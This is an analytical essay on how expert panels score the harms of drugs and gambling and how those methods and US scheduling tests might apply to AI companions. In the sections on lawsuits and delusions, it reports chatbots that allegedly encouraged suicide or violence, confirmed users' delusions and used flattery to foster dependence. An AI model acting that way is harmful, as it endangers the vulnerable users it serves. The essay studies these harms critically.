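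ACMD recognised that a weighted sum requires independent criteria, so that panel members can score each one without knowing the scores on the others, and said that the model met this requirement. That is hard to accept, because the model defines dependence as an urge to continue "despite adverse consequences", which nobody can judge without considering the consequences. A more complicated formula could multiply dependence by damage, but Caulkins and colleagues warn that panels would find such models harder to use and interpret. The problem is especially relevant to AI companions, because a person may find one very hard to give up without suffering any damage from it.

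### A table in place of a single score

Caulkins and colleagues would replace the total with a "harm matrix", a table with a column for each kind of harm and a row for each drug under a particular policy. Every drug would need at least two rows, one for its harms under the present law and one for the harms experts would expect if the law changed. A legislator could then compare street heroin with prescribed heroin, or cocaine at $150 a gram with cocaine at $50.

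The separate columns would keep information that a total loses. Heroin kills many people by overdose but does little damage to their organs, even over many years. Few people die of a nicotine overdose, but smoking kills huge numbers through cancer and heart disease. Whether heroin or tobacco ranks as more harmful depends on how much weight each kind of harm gets, so Caulkins and colleagues think scientists should report these facts without combining them into a total.

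The rows are separate because governments choose between policies, not drugs. Caulkins and colleagues imagine a genie who offers to remove all the harm that one drug does. Nutt's ranking would be a good guide to which drug to pick, but changing a drug's legal status does not remove all its harm and can create new harm. The best policy also depends on the place and time. Alcohol prohibition led to gang violence in the United States in the 1920s but has not done so in modern Saudi Arabia. It is also much easier to keep a rare drug illegal than to ban one that millions already use.

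The table has its own weaknesses. Half of its rows would be forecasts, which are far less certain than estimates of present harm. With two rows for each of 20 drugs and 16 columns, it would also have 640 entries. A busy legislator would still have to combine them, probably by concentrating on a few and ignoring the rest. An MCDA panel at least publishes its weights, so other people can adjust them and see how the ranking changes.

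Rogeberg and colleagues, who included Nutt and Phillips, later tried to combine the two approaches. They kept the weighted sum but scored policies instead of drugs. Their panel compared absolute prohibition, decriminalisation, state control and a free market on 27 criteria, which covered benefits such as well-being and individual liberty as well as harms. Higher scores are better. For alcohol, state control scored 76, decriminalisation 51, a free market 43 and prohibition 41. State control also came first for cannabis.

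This ranking of policies is more useful to a government than a ranking of drugs, and it includes many of the considerations that Caulkins and colleagues had found missing. Values still affect the result. The panel expected prohibition to reduce the medical harm from alcohol, so roughly tripling the weight on health would have put prohibition first. Rogeberg and colleagues also admit that their method makes it hard to tell whether experts score a policy differently because they expect different results or because they care about different things.

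### Nutt's defence

Nutt replied to his critics in the same journal. Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), a summary from the journal's publisher, quotes him as conceding that the analysis "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". He argued that every decision on a drug's legal class already reduces its harms to a single point on a scale, so politicians are used to such estimates. The summary refers to his 2007 ranking, while the critics' figures came from the 2010 one, but the argument applies to both.

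Other researchers supported him on practical grounds. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall argued that governments were ignoring the evidence altogether, so getting them to use a flawed ranking would achieve more than perfecting it. Ingeborg Rossow thought that publishing how much harm legal drugs cause might change public opinion in Norway, where people saw illegal drugs as a bigger problem than alcohol. Caulkins and colleagues disagreed, replying that if the public finds it hard to think about several kinds of harm at once, researchers should try to overcome that difficulty instead of accepting it.

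Nutt's defence works well for some uses of the ranking, such as correcting the belief that legal drugs must be mild. A rough score is enough for that, and alcohol scores as harmful under almost any reasonable method. The defence is less convincing when the scores are used to set legal classes. Putting a drug in a legal class has its own consequences, which a harm score doesn't predict. Scoring users' harm per person also consistently understates the harm from common drugs that mostly hurt the people who take them, such as tobacco, so a government that relied on the ranking would keep underestimating the harm these drugs do.

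### What later panels changed

Later panels responded to the criticism about the number of users in different ways. *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (Bonomo, Norman and colleagues, 2019) kept the British method for its main ranking and added a second ranking that counted users. *Drug harms in Canada* (Crépault, Russell and colleagues, 2026) counted users on every criterion. The panel led by Broman in *US drug policy does not align with experts' rankings of drug harms* (2026) also meant to count them.

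| Main ranking | Experts | Drugs | Highest scores | Tobacco | Did harm to users reflect the number of users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, 2010 | — | 20 | Alcohol 72, heroin 55, crack 54 | 26 | No |
| Australia, 2019 | 25 | 22 | Alcohol 77, crystal methamphetamine 66, heroin 58 | 32 | No |
| Canada, 2026 | 20 | 16 | Alcohol 79, tobacco 45, non-prescription opioids 33 | 45 | Yes |
| US, 2026 | 17 | 19 | Fentanyl 90, methamphetamine 84, crack 83 | 35 | Yes, in principle |

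The scores are not comparable between countries, because each panel gave 100 to the worst drug on its own list and set its own weights. Alcohol's scores of 79 in Canada and 73 in the United States do not mean that it does more harm in Canada.

The Australian study shows most clearly how counting users changes a ranking, because the same panel produced both rankings. For the second, Bonomo and colleagues multiplied each drug's score for harm to users by the share of Australians who used it, then adjusted the weights. Cigarettes rose from fifth place to second and cannabis from 13th to fourth. Fentanyls, a group of extremely strong opioids, had the highest score for harm to users, but only about one Australian in a thousand took them, and they fell to 17th. The difference in weights between the British and European panels produced much smaller changes.

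The correction depends on who counts as a user. The Australian study counted daily smokers and people who drank at risky levels, but for most other drugs it counted anyone who had taken them in the past year. If the experts were thinking of regular users when they scored the harms of cannabis, including people who tried it only once that year would have exaggerated its total harm.

The Canadian panel met in Toronto in November 2024 and considered both the severity of each harm and the number of people who use the drug. Alcohol ranked worst on nine of the 16 criteria, and tobacco moved up to second place overall. Crépault and colleagues found the same top six, in a similar order, in a separate Canadian study of what drugs cost the country in health care, lost work and crime. This supports the ranking, although panel members could draw on such evidence when scoring the drugs.

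Although the Canadian ranking accounts for the number of users, it still leaves out benefits, combines dependence and damage in one score, and includes harms that depend on the law. Cannabis is legal in Canada, and more than 70% of buyers now get it from legal sources, yet organised crime contributed most to its score. The panel also had to estimate the number of users for some illegal drugs. Some members thought its figure for methamphetamine was too low, and a higher one would have moved the drug above cocaine.

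The American ranking is the only one of these in which alcohol did not come first. Alcohol came fifth, with a score of 73, behind fentanyl, methamphetamine, crack and heroin. The overdose crisis partly explains this, and the panel gave drug-specific mortality the joint highest weight. The panel also added criteria for withdrawal and for legal consequences such as imprisonment, so American drug law directly raises the scores of illegal drugs.

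The American scores probably don't measure total harm. Broman reports that harm to users was supposed to cover both how badly each person suffers and how many people do. But the panel defined drug-specific mortality as the risk of death from a single use, which does not depend on the number of users. Methamphetamine scored more than twice as high as tobacco in the United States, but less than half as high as tobacco in Canada. The two countries' drug problems differ, but probably not enough to explain this reversal. Some panel members had suggested scoring severity and number of users separately, which would have made the final scores easier to interpret.

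Broman also compares the scores with the American legal schedules and finds a correlation of −0.26, so the more strictly controlled drugs had slightly lower harm scores. With only 19 drugs, a correlation this small could easily arise by chance. The result still suggests that the schedules do not follow the experts' view of harm. But as Caulkins and colleagues argued about earlier rankings, such a mismatch does not by itself show that the law is wrong. Schedules take account of medical use as well as harm.

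The American scores correlate strongly (0.72 to 0.89) with those from Britain, Europe, Australia and New Zealand. Broman takes this as evidence that the findings are valid, since they now reflect the judgement of more than 100 experts. However, the panels were not fully independent, and any mistakes in their shared method would affect all of their scores. They started from the same British criteria, and Phillips ran both the American and the Canadian meetings. *Assessment of drug harm by final-year medical students and ChatGPT* (2026) notes that one senior author took part in all five of the earlier rankings it reviewed, and that this probably contributed to their agreement.

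Most of these rankings reveal little about children. The American panel considered adults, and the Canadian one considered the whole population aged 15 and over. New Zealand's researchers, however, ranked harms for the total population and then separately for young people aged 12 to 17, using a second panel to score the harms to the younger group. They describe their method in an article for Drug Science, a British research charity.

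## Scoring gambling and AI companions on a drug-harm scale

The panels that ranked drugs scored only substances, so their results don't show whether the method works for behaviours. In January 2026, British researchers tried it on gambling. *The Gambling Harms Severity Index (GHSI)* (Close, Statton and colleagues, 2026) reports that an expert panel gave high-risk gambling 94.7 points out of 100, high-risk alcohol use 94.6 and high-risk cocaine use 86.8. If a behaviour can score as high as alcohol use, a high score for AI companions is conceivable. But the gambling result depends heavily on how the researchers set up the comparison.

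### How the panel scored gambling

Eight panellists met for two days with an independent facilitator. They compared low-, medium- and high-risk gambling with high-risk use of alcohol, powder cocaine and cannabis. High-risk gambling meant scoring at least 8 on the Problem Gambling Severity Index, a standard questionnaire. For the drugs, high risk meant meeting at least six of the 11 DSM-5 criteria for a substance use disorder.

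The panel considered harm to mental wellbeing, physical wellbeing, finances, work and study, close relationships and social connection, plus "ethical lapses" such as deceit or misuse of shared money. It scored each of these seven separately for the user and for other people, giving 14 criteria. Panellists scored alone, then discussed their scores and agreed on a final figure. They then set swing weights, with harm to the user and harm to others counting equally overall.

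Gambling and alcohol had almost the same total score, but for different reasons. The panel judged that alcohol did more physical damage, while gambling did much more financial damage and somewhat more damage to mental health. Medium-risk gambling scored the same as high-risk cannabis use and far below high-risk gambling. The panellists at first questioned this gap, then decided it was real, because a gambler who starts chasing losses can get into serious trouble very quickly.

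Gambling's 0.1-point lead over alcohol is too small to be meaningful. When the researchers varied the scores and weights that panellists had disagreed about, gambling and alcohol sometimes swapped places, while cocaine stayed third. Alcohol and cocaine took the top two places only after a drastic change, such as counting only physical harm to the user. These tests show that small disagreements within the panel had little effect on the ranking, but a different panel might have disagreed by more. Outsiders can't easily run their own tests, because the report doesn't give the other swing weights as numbers.

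Gambling's total of 94.7 is also not on the same scale as alcohol's 72 in the 2010 drug ranking. In that ranking, 0 meant no harm, but here it means the harm done by low-risk gambling, the mildest option on the list. According to the report, an option with 50 points is half as harmful as one with 100, but that can't be right if 0 stands for some harm. An AI companion that did less harm than low-risk gambling would get a negative score.

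### Comparing only people with serious problems

The gambling study scored people at a stated level of risk, so it avoided the main fault of the 2010 ranking, which mixed harm per user with harm to the whole country. Its result shows how badly off someone with a serious gambling problem is compared with someone with a serious drinking problem, but not how likely a person who places a bet is to develop a serious gambling problem.

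The definitions also partly determine the scores. Several DSM-5 criteria describe harm, such as failing at work or giving up important activities, so anyone who meets six criteria is likely to be badly harmed. Almost any activity would look very harmful if researchers examined only the people whose lives it had damaged. If a panel defined high-risk companion use by the loss of sleep, jobs and friends, it would almost certainly give that use a high score, and we would learn little about companions in general.

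Total harm depends on how many people are in each risk group, and estimates vary widely. Close and colleagues use two national surveys, one of which puts 2.7% of people in the high-risk gambling group and the other 0.2%. They estimate that low-risk and medium-risk gamblers together account for 46% to 76% of the total loss of wellbeing, depending on the survey and the measure. AI companions may show the same pattern. A slight loss of sleep or human company among millions of users could outweigh severe harm to a few thousand, and a comparison of only high-risk users would leave out this wider harm.

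### Criteria and panellists chosen for gambling

The researchers took the seven kinds of harm from a framework they had built from a literature review and interviews with 40 people harmed by gambling, including gamblers' relatives and friends. Physical health is one of the seven, and death has no separate criterion. In the 2010 ranking, deaths and physical damage made up 43% of the weight on harm to users. If the gambling panel had started from the 2010 criteria, alcohol would probably have finished ahead.

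The framework may also count some suffering more than once. Close and colleagues describe how debt can damage a gambler's mental health, which can then damage relationships. These harms are separate, but panellists may find it hard to score each one without thinking of the others.

Using the same criteria for AI companions would distort the scores in different ways. Many companions are cheap or free, so financial harm, which added a lot to gambling's total, would be low for most users. Assessors would have to score the harm from a chatbot that encourages a delusion or sends sexual messages to a child under a broad heading such as mental wellbeing.

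All eight panellists knew about gambling harm and about at least one of the drugs. Six had personal experience of harm, six had worked in treatment or support services, and three were researchers. People who have lived through an addiction may know more than a pharmacologist about its effects on debt, secrecy and family life. But the project recruited the panellists through its own committees and contacts, and none was there as an expert on drugs alone. A panel of liver specialists might well have ranked alcohol higher. The choice of panel would matter even more for companions, because a bereaved parent, a psychiatrist and a loneliness researcher have probably seen very different users. They would also have much less shared data to settle their disagreements.

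Close and colleagues argue that data on quality of life support the panel's ranking. Their own survey found a large reduction in health-related quality of life among people with severe gambling harm. But an analysis they cite, which used similar methods, found almost no reduction among people dependent on alcohol. These results don't show that gambling and alcohol are equally harmful, although the measure may be poor at detecting harm from alcohol.

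### Applying the 16 drug criteria to companions

A panel scoring AI companions would first have to decide what to score, because "AI companions" is too broad a category. Nicotine products illustrate the problem. *Estimating the harms of nicotine-containing products using the MCDA approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) reports a panel's scores for 12 products. Cigarettes scored 100, small cigars 64 and pipes 21, while the other nine scored 15 or less. All 12 contain nicotine, so most of the difference comes from how each product delivers it. Two companions that run on the same language model could likewise differ greatly in harm if only one of them sends romantic messages late at night.

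For any particular product, a panel could work through the 16 criteria of the 2010 ranking.

| Criterion | Possible meaning for a companion | Best evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-specific mortality | None | None |
| Drug-related mortality | Suicides and other deaths that use contributed to | Allegations |
| Drug-specific damage | None | None |
| Drug-related damage | Self-harm, lost sleep, missed meals | Allegations, users' accounts |
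| Dependence | Difficulty stopping despite harm | Users' accounts, questionnaires, a few clinical cases |
| Drug-specific mental impairment | Delusions that conversations start or strengthen | Case reports |
| Drug-related mental impairment | Depression, loneliness | Experiments |
| Loss of tangibles | Lost jobs, failed courses, overspending | Users' accounts |
| Loss of relationships | Lost friends and partners | Experiments on milder effects, users' accounts |
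| Injury to others | Violence that a chatbot encourages | Allegations |
| Crime | Other crimes that a chatbot encourages | Very little |
| Environmental damage | Electricity and water for data centres | Estimates for AI in general |
| Family adversities | Neglect, family breakdown, bereavement | Allegations, users' accounts |
| International damage | Little clear meaning | None |
| Economic cost | Health care, lost work | Very little |
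| Community | Less contact between neighbours and friends | Indirect evidence from experiments |

Drug-specific mortality doesn't apply to AI companions, because conversation has no lethal dose to compare with the usual dose. Direct organ damage doesn't apply either. A companion would score 0 on both criteria, so its total under the 2010 weights could not exceed 90.8. That limit is reasonable if a panel is comparing companions with heroin. If it is comparing companions only with each other, both criteria should get no weight, because identical scores can't affect the ranking.

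The distinction between "specific" and "related" harm needs rewording too, because a companion affects people through words instead of chemistry. A panel could distinguish harm caused by what the companion writes, such as encouragement to self-harm, from harm caused by the time and attention a user gives it, such as gradual isolation.

The evidence in the table varies in strength. An allegation in a lawsuit is one side's account. A case report is a clinician's description of a patient, which is more reliable about symptoms but rarely establishes their cause. To score a criterion well, a panel needs to know what share of users are harmed and how that compares with similar people who don't use the product.

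### Deaths alleged in lawsuits

As of 25 October 2026, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury, according to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a court-records review on an app maker's website. The best-known case is Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI's maker over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of her claims go forward without deciding whether they were true. The parties then settled, and the case ended in October 2026 without a finding on whether the app had contributed to the boy's death.

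A settlement is weak evidence either way, because a company may pay to avoid losing or to avoid a trial. Character.AI's bankruptcy in the same month is also inconclusive. The company's statement, *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), refers to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" without saying how much each contributed.

Many of the newer suits concern ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes complaints that eight state attorneys general filed against OpenAI on 14 October. The states mainly accuse the company of claiming without basis that its products were safe, and their examples of harm include encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it. They also allege that OpenAI used flattery and imitation of human emotion to make users dependent.

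Private plaintiffs sued on the same day, including the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*, his father says ChatGPT led Mathias to believe someone with his character was bound to suffer. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI.

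These suits can't be used to calculate a death rate, because some plaintiffs are alive and suing over other injuries, many bereaved families may never sue, and some of the deaths would have happened anyway. Nearly 50,000 Americans die by suicide each year. If the 4% of adults who use chatbots for companionship had an average risk of suicide, about 2,000 of them would die this way each year even if chatbots had no effect. Their risk may well be above average, since many people turn to companions because they are lonely. The same uncertainty makes it hard to count the lives that companions have saved.

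A chat log that shows a chatbot encouraging a suicidal teenager to end their life is still strong evidence that the product is dangerous, even if nobody can establish what the teenager would have done without it. A log in which a user only confides suicidal thoughts is much weaker evidence, because people in crisis confide in whoever is available.

The evidence for injury to others again consists of allegations. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit claiming that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A panel scoring AI companions would have to decide whether to include cases like this, since ChatGPT is a companion for only some of its users.

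### Delusions

Clinicians have published case reports of delusions linked to chatbots. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who came to an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behaviour. A chatbot had appeared to confirm his delusions and had contradicted medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode to drugs, so the chatbot may have made his illness worse without starting it.

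*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to hospital after a week of total insomnia, confusion and bizarre behaviour. She had delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors and politicians. On her phone, her parents found thousands of messages exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months. The chatbot had told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and when she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers.

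Those replies closely resemble her delusions. But she also had cold symptoms and a mild fever, and both infection and severe lack of sleep can contribute to psychotic symptoms. A growing delusion might also have led her to ask the chatbot about ancestors.

Lawsuits contain similar stories. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes one in which a man with bipolar disorder alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. A clinician's report would be better evidence that he was deluded at the time, but even a clinician could not easily separate the chatbot's effect from the course of his illness.

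Researchers have proposed a plausible mechanism for how chatbots might contribute to psychosis. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, suggest that a user's existing vulnerability interacts with a chatbot's flattery and false statements. Tong, Gong and Yao (2026), in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, describe a feedback loop between user and chatbot, but treat "AI-induced psychosis" as a working idea, not an established diagnosis.

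The 2010 ranking already covered drug-induced psychosis, so a panel could easily apply the same criterion to delusions caused by chatbots. It could be fairly confident that some companions deserve a score above 0, but it would have to guess how far above, because no one seems to have measured how often chatbots cause delusions.

### Relationships and families

The evidence on loss of relationships is better, though mostly about mild effects. The randomised trials of flattery and of giving up ChatGPT measured small changes in people's social lives, far less serious than losing a marriage. To score serious losses, a panel would have to rely mainly on what users have written about themselves.

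Researchers could measure effects on families as the gambling study did. Close and colleagues analysed answers from 2,306 people affected by someone else's gambling, who were asked ten questions about the harm it had done them. Health-related quality of life was about 26% lower in those with severe harm than in those with none, after adjustment for income, mental illness and many other factors. For gamblers with severe harm, it was 32% lower. A survey taken at one time can't prove that gambling caused all of this difference. There appears to be no comparable survey of AI companion users' partners and parents.

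Companions may harm families as much as gambling does, even though they cost less. In interviews for the gambling study, people often described secrecy and betrayal as more damaging to close relationships than the lost money. A woman who discovers that her husband has hidden an AI girlfriend from her for a year might feel just as betrayed. She might also not mind, so researchers would have to ask partners instead of inferring harm from users' hours.

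### When a product is hard to leave but does little damage

A panel with good evidence on every criterion would still have to decide how to combine dependence with other harms. Suppose it gave two companions the following invented scores.

| | Dependence | Other harm | Average | Multiplied, then divided by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 80 | 5 | 42.5 | 4 |
| Product B | 20 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

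Most of A's users would hate to give it up, but it does them little damage. B's users could easily leave, but B gives them reckless advice while they stay. With equal weights, averaging makes A slightly more harmful:

- A: (80 + 5) ÷ 2 = 42.5
- B: (20 + 60) ÷ 2 = 40

Multiplying reverses the order and makes B three times as harmful:

- A: 80 × 5 ÷ 100 = 4
- B: 20 × 60 ÷ 100 = 12

A's high average comes almost entirely from people's reluctance to leave it. Multiplying the scores instead of averaging them treats dependence as harmful only to the extent that it keeps people using something that damages them. This is closer to how most of us think about attachment, since we don't usually count reluctance to lose a good friend as a harm.

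The choice matters because many companions may resemble Product A. In the British trial, warm chatbots made people sadder to say goodbye but didn't measurably affect their mental health. If a panel simply added dependence to other harm, a companion could score high mainly because people were fond of it.

Multiplying has its own problems. A product that nobody found hard to leave would score 0, even if a single conversation with it led to a death. Multiplying also requires a scale where 0 means no harm. Suppose the panel had set 0 at the level of a mildly harmful product, as the gambling panel did, and the true figures for other harm were 40 points higher, at 45 for A and 100 for B. Multiplying would then give 36 for A and 20 for B, so A would again score as more harmful. The averages would rise to 62.5 and 60, but the gap between them would stay the same.

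The 2010 weights would change the scores again, to about 9 for A and 58 for B, if dependence kept its weight of 5.7 out of 100 and other harm took the remaining 94.3. Equal weights give dependence half the total weight and the 2010 weights give it very little, so a panel should publish separate scores for dependence and other harm, whatever formula it uses to combine them.

Even the separate scores would not show how harm is spread among users, which would matter to a parent deciding whether to let a teenager use Product A. A score of 5 for other harm could mean that every user loses a little sleep, or that one user in 20 suffers the worst harm on the scale and the rest suffer none.

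### What a companion panel would need

No expert panel appears to have published harm scores for AI companions. The nearest equivalent, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham et al., 2026), covers AI risks in general. It surveyed 272 experts about 24 risks in three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their answers. "Overreliance & unsafe use" ranked 20th for severity, but 8th when the experts chose the three risks that concerned them most.

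We can learn little about companions from these positions. The category also covers reliance on AI in fields such as medicine, and the severity scale went up to catastrophes with more than a million deaths, so a product that made millions of people slightly lonelier would score very low. Also, only experts who specialised in a risk rated its severity, while all the experts answered the question about their main concerns.

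A panel scoring AI companions would need to name the products and versions it assessed, because an update can change a companion's personality. It should score children separately from adults, as researchers in New Zealand did with drugs. Including alcohol, gambling and an ordinary social media app would give readers familiar scores for comparison.

The panel would also have to choose a baseline for measuring harm. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) proposes comparing the actual world with one without the companion and with one where the companion is more responsibly designed. On this definition, a companion harms people if they are worse off overall than they would be in either alternative. A lonely man might be better off with a flattering companion than with none, but worse off than with one that encouraged him to ring his sister. The panel should score the two comparisons separately,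 because the flattering companion would count as beneficial under the first and harmful under the second.

To score deaths and delusions, the panel would need companies to disclose how many people use each product, and researchers to follow users and similar non-users over time. Without that data, it could give each uncertain criterion a range of scores and calculate the total at both ends. It would also need new weights, because under the 2010 weights, raising the score for drug-related mortality from 0 to 100 adds only 6.4 points to the total. A panel that reused those weights could be completely wrong about suicides with little effect on a companion's total.

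## Abuse potential: the criteria for scheduling a drug

An expert panel's harm score has no direct legal effect. To schedule a drug, American officials normally have to find that it has abuse potential, meaning that people are likely to take it non-medically for its psychological effects. Even a very harmful drug can lack abuse potential. Chemotherapy drugs, for example, damage healthy tissue but are not scheduled, because people don't take them for pleasure. Scheduling law applies to drugs that people are likely to seek out, so it is a tempting model for products that companies design to bring people back.

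### Eight factors and five schedules

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 gives the power to schedule drugs to the Attorney General, who has delegated it to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), a law-enforcement agency. The United States Code's *Authority To Control; Standards and Schedules* (2023) lists eight factors that officials must consider. In plainer words, they are:

1. how likely people are to abuse the drug, either in itself or compared with other drugs;
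2. what science shows about its pharmacological effect;
3. how much scientists know about it in general;
4. how people have abused it in the past and how they abuse it now;
5. how widespread, lasting and serious that abuse is;
6. whether it endangers public health;
7. how readily it causes psychological or physical dependence;
8. whether it is an "immediate precursor", a chemical that manufacturers turn directly into a controlled drug.

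The health department evaluates the drug first, and if it recommends against control, the Attorney General may not schedule it. The Act does not assign weights to the factors or set a threshold for scheduling. The first, fourth and fifth factors concern abuse itself, and it is hard to see how an official could judge the first without the other two. Lawrence and Pozen (2026), in *Drug Scheduling as Institutional Design*, cite an old government memorandum that called the factors "for the most part vague and redundant".

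Officials must then make the findings for a particular schedule.

| Schedule | Abuse potential | Accepted medical use? | Further finding | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | No | No accepted safety even under medical supervision | Heroin |
| II | High | Yes, perhaps severely restricted | Abuse may cause severe dependence | OxyContin |
| III | Lower than in I and II | Yes | Abuse may cause moderate or low physical dependence, or high psychological dependence | Ketamine |
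| IV | Low compared with III | Yes | Limited dependence compared with III | Xanax |
| V | Low compared with IV | Yes | Limited dependence compared with IV | Codeine cough medicine |

The lower schedules are defined by comparison, which works because Congress wrote the first lists of drugs into the Act. An official scheduling a new sedative can compare it with Xanax, but the first official to schedule an AI companion would have no scheduled companion to compare it with.

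The *Comprehensive Drug Abuse Prevention and Control Act of 1970*, which contains the Controlled Substances Act, excludes spirits, wine, beer and tobacco from the definition of a controlled substance. According to Lawrence and Pozen, Congress gave no explanation. Without the exemption, whisky would be a strong candidate for Schedule I, since many people abuse it and doctors do not prescribe it. Anyone who argues that AI companions should be scheduled because they meet the criteria therefore has to explain why the same argument fails for whisky.

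In an emergency, the Attorney General can put a drug in Schedule I after 30 days' notice, considering only the fourth, fifth and sixth factors. The order lasts up to two years and can be extended for up to one more, and the courts cannot review it.

### The international test

The 1971 Convention on Psychotropic Substances, a United Nations treaty that covers drugs such as LSD, amphetamines and sedatives, has a shorter test. Under Article 2, the World Health Organization (WHO) must make two findings before it recommends control. First, the drug must be able to cause dependence, and it must stimulate or depress the central nervous system in a way that produces hallucinations or disturbs movement, thinking, behaviour, perception or mood. A drug also meets this requirement if it can lead to abuse and ill effects similar to those of a drug already under the treaty. Second, there must be enough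 evidence that people are abusing the drug, or are likely to, for it to be a public health and social problem that warrants international control.

WHO relies on its Expert Committee on Drug Dependence, outside specialists who review the evidence on each drug. The committee's recommendations go to the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs, whose member states vote. The treaty makes WHO's assessment decisive on medical and scientific matters, but the Commission may also consider economic, social, legal and administrative factors. The committee weighs a drug's benefits against its abuse. For example, people take ketamine recreationally in many countries, but the committee has repeatedly advised against international control because hospitals in poor countries depend on it as an anaesthetic.

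These decisions can affect American law directly. Under the United States Code, when the treaty requires control of a drug and the usual American procedure would take too long, the Attorney General must place the drug in Schedule IV or V temporarily, without making the usual findings.

If the treaty covered more than substances, an AI companion might pass the first part of the test, since some users appear dependent and a conversation can change someone's mood. The second part would be harder to pass because there is little evidence that companions' design features harm the population as a whole. Mood-altering conversation is so common that a test requiring both a worrying property and a social problem suits companions better than one requiring only the property.

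### How regulators measure abuse potential

The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Assessment of Abuse Potential of Drugs* (2017) defines abuse as the intentional, non-therapeutic use of a drug, "even once", to get a desired psychological or physiological effect. Use can meet this definition without causing addiction or harm. Physical dependence alone doesn't show that a drug has abuse potential. For example, patients can feel ill when they stop taking antidepressants or beta-blockers, but people rarely take these drugs for fun.

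If a new drug acts on the brain, the manufacturer first checks which receptors it binds to and then tests it in animals, usually rats. In a self-administration study, a rat learns to press a bar for food, at first once per reward and eventually ten times. The researchers then replace the food with an intravenous dose of a known drug of abuse, and check that the rat loses interest when the bar delivers only an inactive liquid. Finally, they offer the new drug. If the rat presses the bar much more for it than for the inactive liquid, the drug will probably be rewarding to people too.

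The method misses some drugs, such as hallucinogens, which people take for pleasure but rats do not usually work for. So researchers also run a second kind of study, which tests whether a new drug feels like a known one. They train rats to press one bar after the known drug and another after the inactive liquid, then give them the new drug. If a rat then presses the first bar more than 80% of the time, it is treating the two drugs as alike.

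If the animal studies or early clinical trials raise concerns, the manufacturer usually has to run a human abuse potential study. The participants are recreational users of similar drugs who are not currently dependent on them. According to FDA slides, experienced users are often better at describing a drug's effects, while novices may find the same effects unpleasant.

Participants must first show that they can tell a known drug from a placebo. They rate "Drug Liking" from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral. To qualify, a person must rate the placebo between 40 and 60 and the known drug outside that range, with at least 15 points between them. In the main study, each participant takes a placebo, the known drug and at least three doses of the new drug on separate occasions. One dose is normally two or three times the highest doctors would prescribe, since recreational users often take more than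 patients. Neither participants nor staff know which treatment is which. Participants repeatedly rate how much they like the treatment over the following hours, and later rate how willing they would be to take it again.

The statistical test presumes that the new drug is a problem. Let C, T and P be the average peak liking for the known drug, the test drug and the placebo. The researchers choose three margins in advance, d₁, d₂ and d₃, and look for evidence that:

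- C − P > d₁, so the study can detect a drug that people like;
- C − T > d₂, so people like the new drug less than the known one;
- T − P < d₃, so they like it hardly more than a placebo.

Suppose the known drug averages 80, the new drug 65 and the placebo 50, and all three margins are 10. If the estimates are precise enough, the study passes the first two tests, because the known drug scores 30 points above the placebo and 15 above the new drug. It fails the third, because the new drug scores 15 points above the placebo. The new drug would appear to have some abuse potential, but less than the known drug. A small, imprecise study would help the manufacturer even less, because the new drug is presumed to have abuse potential until the data show otherwise, just as a medicine is presumed not to work in a trial of its effectiveness.

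### A liking test for companions

Researchers could adapt much of the human study. They would recruit adults who enjoy AI companions but are not dependent on them, and give each person several chatbots with the same plain interface. A dry but competent assistant would serve as the placebo. The known product would be a companion that people find hard to leave, according to its maker's records. The product under test would come in three strengths, including one warmer than the version on sale. Participants would rate how much they liked each conversation right after it, and the next day they would rate how much they wanted to return.

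The assessment would have to omit the animal stage because rats can't talk to an AI companion. That stage's main advantage is that it measures wanting through behaviour, which researchers could do with people instead. The day after each conversation, participants could do dull clerical tasks to earn ten more minutes with the character, and the number they completed would measure wanting separately from liking.

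Blinding would be difficult because participants would see a companion's warmth in its first message, whereas someone who takes an unmarked capsule has to infer what it contains from how they feel. Researchers could hide the brand and the purpose of the study, but not the trait they were testing. Drug trials have a milder form of this problem, since experienced users often recognise a stimulant within the hour.

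People would also remember earlier conversations. FDA advises leaving enough time between treatments for the body to clear the previous drug, typically five half-lives (a half-life is the time in which the amount in the blood falls by half), but memories of a character do not fade at a predictable rate. A participant who had grown fond of the first companion might judge the second a poor replacement. Assigning each person to only one product would avoid this, but if a person's ratings of two products have a correlation of 0.5, it would take about four times as many participants as having everyone try both.

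A drug's peak effect usually comes within hours, but attachment to an AI companion can take weeks to form, so a one-day study would mostly measure novelty. The FDA's usual eligibility rules would also exclude many of the users of most concern, since participants are typically 18 to 55 and have no serious psychiatric condition.

The hardest problem is deciding what a high score means. Suppose the researchers also tested a phone call with a close friend, and it scored 85 for liking, compared with 75 for the companion. Participants would probably do plenty of dull tasks for another call, too. By the drug test's logic, the call would have more abuse potential than the companion. FDA deals with a similar problem by considering what a medicine is for. If an antidepressant lifts someone's mood or a sleeping pill makes them drowsy, with no clear sign of euphoria, the agency doesn't treat that effect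 alone as evidence of abuse potential. A companion is meant to comfort people, so regulators would have to discount comfort in the same way, which would remove much of the liking score.

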